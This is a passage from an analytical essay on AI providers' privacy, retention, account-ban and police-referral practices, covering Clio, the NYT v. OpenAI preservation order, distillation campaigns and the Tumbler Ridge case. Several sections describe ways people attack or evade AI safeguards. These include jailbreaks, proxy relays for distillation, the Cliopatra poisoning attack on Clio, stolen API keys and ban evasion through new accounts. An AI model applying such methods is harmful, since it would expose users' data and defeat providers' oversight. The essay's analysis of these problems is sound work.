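The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, restrains the government, not private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court allowed the agents to repeat the employees' search without a warrant because the agents learned nothing from it that the employees hadn't already learned.

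The law is less clear when only software has scanned a file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the officer had gone further than Google's search, but other appeals courts have approved similar conduct.

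An AI provider could face the same problem if a classifier flags a conversation that no employee has read. The match in *Wilson* was at least to images that somebody had seen before. A score of 0.9 for cyberattacks gives much less information about a conversation, so an officer who reads the conversation will learn far more than the provider knew.

A company's search can also become a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. Courts consider how far the government encouraged or directed the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for searching. The NSA, CISA and FBI have advised AI companies on signs of distillation to look for, but companies that follow general advice are still protecting their own services. A government request to search one named customer's conversations would be much more likely to make the company a government agent.

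### The order to keep everything

Retention policies make an exception for legal requirements, and that exception can apply to much of a company's service. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order suspended OpenAI's usual practice of removing deleted conversations within 30 days for a large part of its service, but did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or zero-retention API traffic.

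OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. OpenAI said that it stored these records separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them, to meet its legal obligations, so they did not become an archive for its threat investigators.

In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The research on identifying people from their prompts has shown that removing names protects them only partly.

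The publishers have asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. At the start of November 2026, they were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The two disputes show that a provider can face criticism for keeping conversations that users thought they had deleted, and a request for sanctions for not keeping enough.

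### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic built Clio to show its staff what people use Claude for without having them read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the system in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. An algorithm groups the summaries whose embeddings are close together.
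3. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details, and arranges the groups into broader topics.
5. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any that might still identify someone.

Suppose a nurse in a small Norwegian town asks Claude about a dispute with her hospital. The summary might read "the user wants advice on a workplace dispute", and an analyst would see only a group of several thousand conversations about employment problems. If the summary wrongly included the hospital's name, later steps could still remove it.

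Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe traffic in broad terms, but real conversations are messier than artificial ones, and the test did not measure how many campaigns it would find.

Anthropic also compared Clio's ratings of how worrying each group of conversations was with the results of its safety classifiers. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs.

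Anthropic has also used Clio to find coordinated accounts, including a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam meant to influence search engines. Anthropic removed the network because the pattern across accounts broke the rules, even though no single conversation clearly did.

Clio's privacy protections keep an analyst from reading thousands of innocent conversations while looking for a pattern, but its output can't provide the evidence for a ban. Anthropic restricted the results of safety investigations to authorised staff and said it did not use Clio's output to take action automatically. To identify the accounts in a group, an investigator has to open particular accounts under the ordinary access rules.

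The minimum group size also hides small campaigns. With a minimum of 100 accounts, Clio would discard the forty accounts that requested fake invoices in the example at the start. Lowering the minimum to ten would reveal them, but also a group of twelve people discussing the same rare disease.

Researchers have since tried to strengthen these protections and to break them. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a system called Urania that uses differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the results. This protects someone with an unusual illness, but it also makes a very small group of attackers harder to detect.

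In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a version of Clio by planting conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. In tests on artificial medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographic details and one symptom could extract their medical history 39% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per group offers little protection if an attacker controls most of them. But the attacker also needs to see Clio's output, so the risk is greatest for results that a company publishes.

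### Other companies' customers

The hardest privacy case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves people who never chose to use Claude. Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests through the relay described earlier. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs that a user was using a coding tool such as Claude Code, and forwarded some of those users' requests to Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July 2026 to DeepSeek's campaign.

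The forwarded requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database and internal plans for a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. One engineer used DeepSeek to build a police tool that compared people's movements with police records. The Moonshot customer who uploaded surveillance data used footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person. Across the laboratories' campaigns, Anthropic also found the names and email addresses of hundreds of people. Many of their requests came through services that Americans and Europeans commonly use.

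The laboratories had obtained their accounts by fraud. The laboratories' customers had accepted the laboratories' terms but had no agreement with Anthropic, and the person on camera had not agreed to any terms. Anthropic therefore can't use its terms of service to justify reading the customers' data.

Anthropic did have good reason to examine the traffic, because otherwise it couldn't have established that the laboratories were relaying requests or warned the public. But some conclusions require more reading than others. Investigators can count exchanges and connect accounts using metadata, and a small sample of conversations may be enough to confirm that the requests come from customers. Working out that one customer probably belonged to the Chinese military requires reading the content much more closely. That may be justified when the content suggests a serious threat, but Anthropic didn't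 need to do it to ban the relay's accounts.

If the GDPR applies, these customers' expectations count against the provider, because people who choose one company's model don't expect another company's investigators to read their work. The regulation also generally requires a company that obtains people's personal data from someone else to inform them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Whether the GDPR applies may depend on where the people are and how the processing relates to Anthropic's European business.

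Anthropic says the laboratories' practices were probably inconsistent with privacy laws. That may well be right, but a breach by DeepSeek doesn't automatically entitle Anthropic to keep the data. Anthropic's ordinary rules allowed it to store flagged text for up to two years, including text from customers who had done nothing wrong.

If the records contain working credentials, the safest course for the owner would be to get a prompt warning and change the password, but the warning could also alert the laboratory to the investigation. Keeping the credentials is also risky, because a thief who broke into the investigators' files could use them. Investigators could remove passwords and personal details before sharing the records with colleagues, and keep the originals only where they expect to need them as evidence.

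### The argument over retention

Privacy advocates object to storing everyone's conversations to catch a few offenders. Thieves can steal stored conversations and courts can demand them, whatever the provider intended. The New York Times case supports this objection, because OpenAI had to keep conversations that its users had deleted.

Safety teams reply that a monitor can't detect a campaign spread over several days unless it keeps earlier requests, and that software does nearly all the reviewing. Eligible business customers can hold their own encryption keys and see logs of access to their data, so they don't have to rely only on the company's promises. A short retention period and a small number of reviewers reduce the harm a theft or court order could cause, but don't eliminate it.

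Advocates can answer that a provider can retain a memory of past activity without holding text it can read. Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's new safeguards both reflect this view for business customers. Safety teams can reasonably reply that when the customer is the suspect, someone else needs to hold the evidence. This supports keeping more data about customers the provider knows little about, though doing so would put new and small businesses at a disadvantage.

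Users may reasonably doubt that a provider investigating distillation will weigh their privacy fairly, because the provider is protecting its own commercial position as well as the public. Safety teams can reply that distillers also use stolen cards and keys, which harms other people. Outside audits of a sample of investigations would help, because an auditor could check whether analysts had read more than they needed.

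The published cases provide little evidence on whether the 30-day rule works. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, the models that the rule covers. However, the rule had been in force for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and the stronger safeguards on those models may have driven offenders elsewhere. The case of the life-science platform, which used a zero-retention service to hide its content, better supports retention.

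## How much evidence a ban requires

A ban ends a contract, so the provider needs evidence that the account broke the terms. It doesn't need to know who owns the account, or to prove the violation beyond reasonable doubt, which is the standard for a criminal conviction.

### Grounds in the contract

The wording varies by company and type of customer. The table draws on Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. The Google clause is as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

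| Contract | When the provider may suspend or end access |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | "if we believe that you have breached these Terms" |
| Anthropic, businesses | If it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or its users are breaking the rules (suspension) |
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | "if we determine" a breach, or a risk of harm |
| OpenAI, consumers in Europe | The same, but "acting reasonably and objectively" |
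| Google, generative AI services | "if you violate these policies" |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms both prohibit users from bypassing protective measures, so a successful jailbreak breaks the contract whatever the user's purpose. They also prohibit sharing an account or using the service to develop competing models.

A provider can base a ban on whichever breach is easiest to show. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the two venom and toxin projects because the researchers were using Claude from unsupported regions. It didn't have to decide whether the work was meant for medicines or weapons.

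Both companies also hold account owners responsible for all activity under their accounts. A provider could therefore suspend a customer for what a thief did with its API key, although Anthropic promises to restore business customers' access as soon as reasonably possible once they fix the problem.

To ban a whole network, a provider also needs evidence that links the accounts. In the earlier example of forty accounts requesting fake invoices, the provider could ban each account for its own requests. If one of the three operators also had an account used only to write letters to a landlord, none of its requests would break the rules, so the provider would have to show that the same person controls it to ban it. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the throwaway organisations that ran the personas and also the accounts that the operator's employees held directly.

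### Weighing a wrongful ban against a missed one

The contract sets the least evidence a provider needs, but a careful provider may want more. Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, C_wrong the cost of banning an innocent user, and C_missed the harm that a ban would have prevented if the account was abusive. Banning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and leaving the account alone has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Banning is the better choice when

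p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

Suppose an account may be using a jailbreak to write crude jokes, and a wrongful ban would be nine times as harmful as failing to ban a real violator. The threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, so the provider should be at least 90% sure before banning the account. If the account may instead be getting help to make a virus more dangerous, and failing to ban a real violator would be nine times as harmful as a wrongful ban, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

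A provider that banned 1,000 accounts, each with a 10% chance of being abusive, would expect to ban 900 innocent users. A single flag from the detector in the earlier example would not meet even that 10% standard, because fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

The threshold for a ban depends heavily on whose costs the provider counts. Anthropic limits its liability to consumers to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, and does not refund subscribers it bans for a violation. Its business terms exclude liability for losses caused by a suspension. Suppose that missing an abuser would cost $1,000, and that wrongly banning a small software company would lose the provider $200 in fees. If the provider counted only its own losses, the threshold would be a 17% probability of abuse (200 / 1,200). If it also counted the $50,000 the company would lose because its product stopped working,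 the threshold would be 98% (50,200 / 51,200).

Bans that operators can easily get around also need stronger evidence. The operator of the life-science platform returned within days. If a ban prevented only a third of the harm in the virus example, C_missed would fall from 9 to 3 and the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%.

### Measures short of a ban

Providers have milder options than a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, access limits and restrictions on sharing content as well as termination, and says the choice depends partly on the violation's severity and whether the user has broken the rules before. Anthropic also warns users, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It bases warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the whole account, so a few end users could trigger a warning to a large business.

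The more a measure would harm an innocent user, the more evidence it requires. The harm figures in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that the provider uses only one measure.

| Measure | Cost if the user is innocent | Harm prevented if the user is abusive | Better than nothing above | Best choice at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | 1 | 19 | 5% | 5–30% |
| Limit the rate of requests | 10 | 40 | 20% | 30–60% |
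| Ask for identification | 40 | 60 | 40% | 60–96% |
| Ban the account | 900 | 100 | 90% | Over 96% |

At a probability of 92%, a ban is better than doing nothing, but an identity check is better than a ban. The ban has an expected benefit of 92 (92% of 100) and an expected harm of 72 (8% of 900), for a net gain of 20. The identity check has a net gain of 52. Having this milder option therefore raises the threshold for a ban from 90% to about 96%.

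An identity check can produce new evidence, but Anthropic bans accounts that fail, so honest users who can't pass are banned too.

Anthropic can suspend a business customer's access without waiting, but it has to give 30 days' notice before it terminates a contract for a material breach, and the customer can use that time to fix the breach. Anthropic can also require customers to help verify their identity and how they are using the service.

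In distillation cases, Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts "when we are confident" that they belong to an illicit campaign. This standard sounds stricter than the one in its consumer terms, though the company doesn't give a probability. Blocking a request harms an innocent user much less than a ban does, so there is a good case for blocking requests before the evidence is strong enough to ban.

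### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it receives. The latest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The older figures come from the January 2026 and August 2025 versions of that page and from the page's predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
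| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. In the previous six months it overturned 1,700, about 3% of appeals.

Neither percentage is the error rate, because nobody appealed most of the 11.4 million bans. An operator with thousands of fraudulent accounts has little to gain from appealing, and an innocent user may switch to another company's model instead. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number could be much lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. It could also be higher if reviewers reject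 many valid appeals.

The rise in successful appeals is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or banned different kinds of accounts. The totals combine bans for jailbreaks, unsupported locations and every other violation, so they provide no specific information about coordinated campaigns. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

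Anthropic could better estimate how many bans are mistaken by having staff re-examine a random sample without seeing the original decision. If they found 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the estimated error rate would be 2%, or about 228,000 of the latest bans. Staff could still miss errors that don't show up in the records, such as a wrong assumption about who controlled an account.

The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child safety, but don't include a total for bans or appeals. The company publishes some enforcement data in its European transparency reports. However, its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content, so the totals don't directly show how many accounts it banned.

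For comparison, the European Commission says online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under EU rules. Many of those decisions concerned individual posts, which are easier to judge than a suspected link between accounts.

Appeals also take time, and Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are currently slower than normal. A freelancer may lose a contract because of a ban that the company reverses three weeks later. Most banned consumers can export their data, although Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation.

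One mistake can also affect many people. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on a developers' website, relays a report that the start-up Belo lost more than 60 Claude accounts after a vague notice. The report shows how much an organisation can lose at once, but it is weak evidence of an error, because outsiders can't check a ban if even the customer doesn't know the reason for it.

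### Acting at once or watching longer

A provider with enough evidence to ban some accounts may wait, as Anthropic does when it tries to trace a proxy network to an organisation before banning its accounts. An early ban can warn the operators, who may change their methods before investigators find the rest of the network.

Suppose a distillation campaign has 100 accounts, each sending 10,000 requests a day, and the provider has found 40 of them. The operator needs three days to replace banned accounts. Banning the 40 now would prevent 1.2 million requests, but the operator would then hide the other 60. If another week of watching revealed all 100, banning them together would prevent 3 million. Waiting would be worthwhile in that case, but if the week revealed no new accounts, the provider would gain nothing by waiting.

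This calculation treats every request as equally harmful, which is roughly right for distillation, where each answer adds a little to the training data. The total can still be large. One more day of watching at the peak of the Alibaba campaign could have let the campaign collect about twenty times as many exchanges as DeepSeek's whole campaign in the February report.

Waiting is much harder to justify during a break-in. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, bulk data theft began within hours of first access. An investigator who waited a day to find more accounts could have lost the chance to protect the victim.

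Fraud also harms people while investigators watch. The AI personas on the dating apps talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Watching for another two weeks might have revealed more of the operator's accounts, but many of those people would have kept paying to talk to the personas.

A provider can limit the harm from delaying a ban by blocking dangerous answers while leaving the accounts open. While Anthropic investigated the life-science platform, there was evidence that its biology classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the grant application. To counter distillation, Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes answers collected before a ban less useful for training.

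Even patient investigations may not catch everything. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second. Anthropic doesn't say whether it already knew about the second pool. If it did, banning both together would probably have disrupted the campaign more. If it didn't, the move helped expose the rest of the network, and an earlier ban might have exposed it sooner.

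The case for delaying a ban is strongest when the harm builds up slowly, other safeguards limit it, and investigators are still finding new accounts. A time limit would help, because investigators can always find a reason to continue for another week.

### Reasons and complaints in Europe

In the EU, a provider may have to explain a ban, depending on the kind of service it runs. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a hosting service, which stores information for its users, to give reasons when it closes an account because of the user's content. It must state the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule the user broke and the ways to challenge the decision. This duty does not apply to deceptive commercial content sent in high volumes.

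Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, have further duties. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they can't leave decisions on them to software alone. Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision isn't binding.

Chatbots don't fit these categories neatly. A custom version of ChatGPT that someone publishes for others resembles content on a platform, but a private conversation does not. In Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), a Commission spokesman said that large language models could fall under the Act, depending on the individual case.

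OpenAI's 2025 report includes ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Its report for 2024 covered accounts terminated for content violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai are covered, and its overview doesn't list them.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must meet additional duties by January 2027, such as assessing the risks its service poses to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web, and that the Commission may or may not designate it separately. The designation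 doesn't settle who can demand reasons for a ban, because Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act apply to hosting services and platforms, not to search engines as such.

A user banned for writing scam messages in ChatGPT might therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation than a developer banned for sending the same requests through an API. Someone banned for using a stolen card may have no claim under Article 17, because the ban isn't based on content.

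A provider that owes a user an explanation may worry about revealing its methods, but an innocent user who is told only of "suspicious activity" can't offer a useful defence. If the notice said that the account appeared to share payment details with banned accounts, the user could explain that an employer had paid. The provider would still reveal less than if it listed every trace it had found.

Under its policy, OpenAI "may" give users details and reasons. In Europe, it also promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users before terminating their accounts so that they can export their data, unless a warning would be inappropriate or continued access would cause damage. Campaign operators are therefore unlikely to get a warning.

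### Automated bans and the GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not the DSA covers the service. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still automate such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract. It must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

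Losing a chatbot account may be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, depending on how the person uses it. Someone who uses Claude for recipes can easily switch to another model, but a freelance programmer might lose their income. Article 22 protects only people, so a company can't invoke it over the loss of an API account.

Bans may fall under the EU's rule on automated decisions even if a human approves each one. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on the score. Calculating a classifier's score might likewise count as an automated decision if investigators almost always follow it.

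Staff can't examine every ban closely. At five minutes each, reviewing Anthropic's roughly 63,000 bans a day would take about 650 people working eight hours a day. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these bans a person reviewed. Automated bans are easier to defend for a batch of accounts opened with the same stolen card than for an account with two years of ordinary use and one suspicious link.

### Researchers who test safeguards

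Good-faith researchers often send the same requests as attackers. On a public service, the six testers who attacked the stateful monitor would have looked very much like a coordinated campaign.

A provider might be certain that such researchers had broken its terms and still think it very unlikely that they meant harm. The contract would allow a ban for the breach alone, but p in the formula is the probability of abuse. A wrongful ban also does more harm than usual here, because the public may lose a chance to learn about a weakness.

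*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models or published their findings. It proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's vulnerability disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the proposal, researchers would in return have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

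Reid Southen, one of the co-authors, says in VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* that the image-generation company Midjourney banned him three times, costing him nearly $300. He says the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating the model and posting his results on images that may infringe copyright. The timing suggests a connection, but the article gives his account, and Midjourney may have had a contractual right to ban him.

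Providers have since adopted parts of the idea. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted defenders more freedom, and its HackerOne programme invites outsiders to report jailbreaks. But the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms that forbid bypassing safeguards make no exception for research. A researcher who hasn't joined a programme still depends on the company's goodwill, and may have to ask the company they intend to criticise for access.

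Providers have reason to be careful about a general exemption for researchers, because attackers could pose as them. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. A record of reporting flaws is therefore some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't prove it.

An independent body, such as a university, could register researchers and their test accounts in advance. The provider would then know which accounts belonged together without choosing the researchers itself. It could still block answers that would be dangerous no matter who received them, and it could suspend an account that started attacking real victims.

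## Reporting to the police and proving a case in court

A provider can ban an account itself, but it needs the police or a court to search a home, seize a website or punish anyone. The law often permits providers to report misuse but seldom requires it. The few reporting requirements cover particular crimes or very large disasters, so they don't apply to most jailbreak campaigns.

### Reports a provider must make

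Under US law (18 U.S.C. 2258A), an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The duty also covers child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report. The statute doesn't require providers to search for the material, but many do. Anthropic scans uploads and reported 5,005 pieces of content between July and December 2025, about one for every 290 accounts it banned in that period.

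Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is broader, requiring a hosting service that comes to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly tell the authorities of the country concerned, even if the crime is only likely to happen. This would cover a campaign to plan kidnappings but not one to write spam. As with the rules on explaining bans, it is unclear how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

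California, New York and the EU also require some AI developers to report incidents, mostly to regulators.

| Law | Deadline | Does it cover misuse by users? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in extreme cases, such as a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Much as in California |
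| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Possibly, if the model led "directly or indirectly" to a death or other serious harm |

A gang that used 5,000 accounts to defraud pensioners would probably not trigger either state's law. The EU's definition is wider because a single death can count. But it refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and lawyers could dispute whether a model has malfunctioned when a user has jailbroken it. These laws are also meant to keep regulators informed about dangerous models, rather than to help the police identify suspects.

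### Reports a provider may make

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from disclosing the content of their users' communications, but section 2702 allows exceptions. In an emergency, a provider may give a government agency the relevant messages and account records if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A vague conversation about an attack next year might not meet that test.

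Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, which could cover disclosures about an operator who uses stolen API keys. A provider may also give the police content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, but it would have trouble relying on this exception if its investigators had spent a month looking for the campaign.

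The Act defines a government agency as an American one. A US provider with a warning about someone in Canada may therefore have to go through the FBI or rely on a different exception. If courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, these limits won't apply, and the provider's privacy promises will matter more.

The police can also ask for data. In the US they generally need a warrant for the content of conversations. A subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, is enough for basic details such as a name and means of payment. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and handed over data from 132 accounts. Those figures are two years old, and far more people use chatbots now, so they are a poor guide to current numbers.

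### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. This is the best-known case of a provider banning a dangerous user without telling the police, although she acted alone and not as part of a campaign.

OpenAI had identified her account in June 2025 through automated tools and human investigations that look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to its statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Fortune (2026), citing the Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

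OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, but sources quote that threshold differently. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, quotes it as "an imminent and credible risk". Someone with a credible plan to attack a school in eight months would meet the first version but not the second.

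OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that it keeps the threshold for police referrals high because referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. If OpenAI had linked it to the first, the company would have known that someone it had banned over violence had come back, and could have reconsidered its decision not to tell the police.

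### The new rule and the lawsuits

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria for considering a referral. A user no longer had to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack. In a letter quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI said it "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. Almost any company would say this after a shooting. To judge the new rule, we would need to know how many other accounts meet it, and how many of their users are dangerous.

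Canadian ministers described a meeting with OpenAI that month as "disappointing". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

In September, lawyers announced 30 more lawsuits against OpenAI, in addition to those from seven families already before a federal court in California (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). His government has since also sued the company.

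OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. In its motion, quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, OpenAI said the shooting involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. This suggests OpenAI will argue that other institutions could have prevented the attack.

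In December a judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found no compelling reason for blanket secrecy and rejected an argument based on the Stored Communications Act. She set the release for 8 December and allowed redactions for weapons advice and some identifying details.

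On 7 December OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It said it did not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). California's Supreme Court recognised therapists' duty to protect the person threatened in the 1976 *Tarasoff* case.

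The comparison with a therapist is weak in some ways. OpenAI has no clinical relationship with its users, and the published accounts don't say that the shooter named a victim in June 2025. But the company chose to look for violent users, found this one and had staff discuss her. The plaintiffs can argue that a company that takes on this task must do it with reasonable care. If courts accept that argument without limits, however, a company could reduce its legal risk by looking less carefully.

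OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked, but they also show how many signs of trouble its systems recorded. Frequent refusals don't prove that someone is planning an attack, however.

### Missed warnings and innocent users

The argument for reporting more users is that a call to the police is a small burden compared with the loss of eight lives. The objection is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so under a looser rule officers would mostly visit people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help.

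A hypothetical service has 100 million users, ten of whom will attack someone in the next year. Its reviewers refer eight of the ten to the police, along with one in every 100,000 of the other users. They have then referred eight attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so about 0.8% of the referrals are correct.

Such referrals may still be worthwhile. If failing to refer an attacker is 1,000 times as harmful as referring an innocent person, the formula used earlier for bans gives a threshold of about 0.1% for the probability that the user is an attacker. But a referral only helps if the police can act on it. If they can prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about, the ratio falls to 100 to 1 and the threshold rises to about 1%. The same referrals would then do slightly more harm than good.

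If a looser rule catches a ninth attacker but refers 10,000 innocent users in total, only about one in 9,000 of the additional referrals is correct. The provider should judge the looser rule by these additional referrals, because the stricter rule would have sent the others to the police anyway.

The harm to innocent people also depends on how the police respond. An officer trained in mental health may help a teenager in distress, but armed officers could put them in danger. People who expect to be reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so it can no longer suggest that they get help.

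A national threshold like the one Eby wants would at least make companies follow the same rule. It would work better if the police had a specialist team to assess reports and tell providers which ones had been useful. Providers could then measure their error rate instead of guessing it.

Reports about campaigns can also direct police to the wrong party. If someone sends threats with a stolen API key and the provider gives the police only the name on the account, officers may visit the company whose key was stolen.

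### Storm-2139: from stolen keys to named people

Microsoft faced that problem in its first lawsuit over harmful AI content. In July 2024, its staff found that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. They cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account of the case.

The accounts belonged to customers who had left their keys exposed online, so the investigators focused on the system that connected users to the stolen accounts rather than on the account holders. The system included a program for requesting images, a relay that forwarded the requests, a public website and code published under aliases. The relay saved images to a computer in Virginia. Many images carried Content Credentials, a label that Microsoft attaches to show that its AI made a picture, which helped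 establish where the images came from but not who had requested them.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The case began under seal, which kept the defendants from learning of it before the court could act. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize the website. A judge can grant such orders on the plaintiff's evidence alone, so they didn't establish that anyone was liable.

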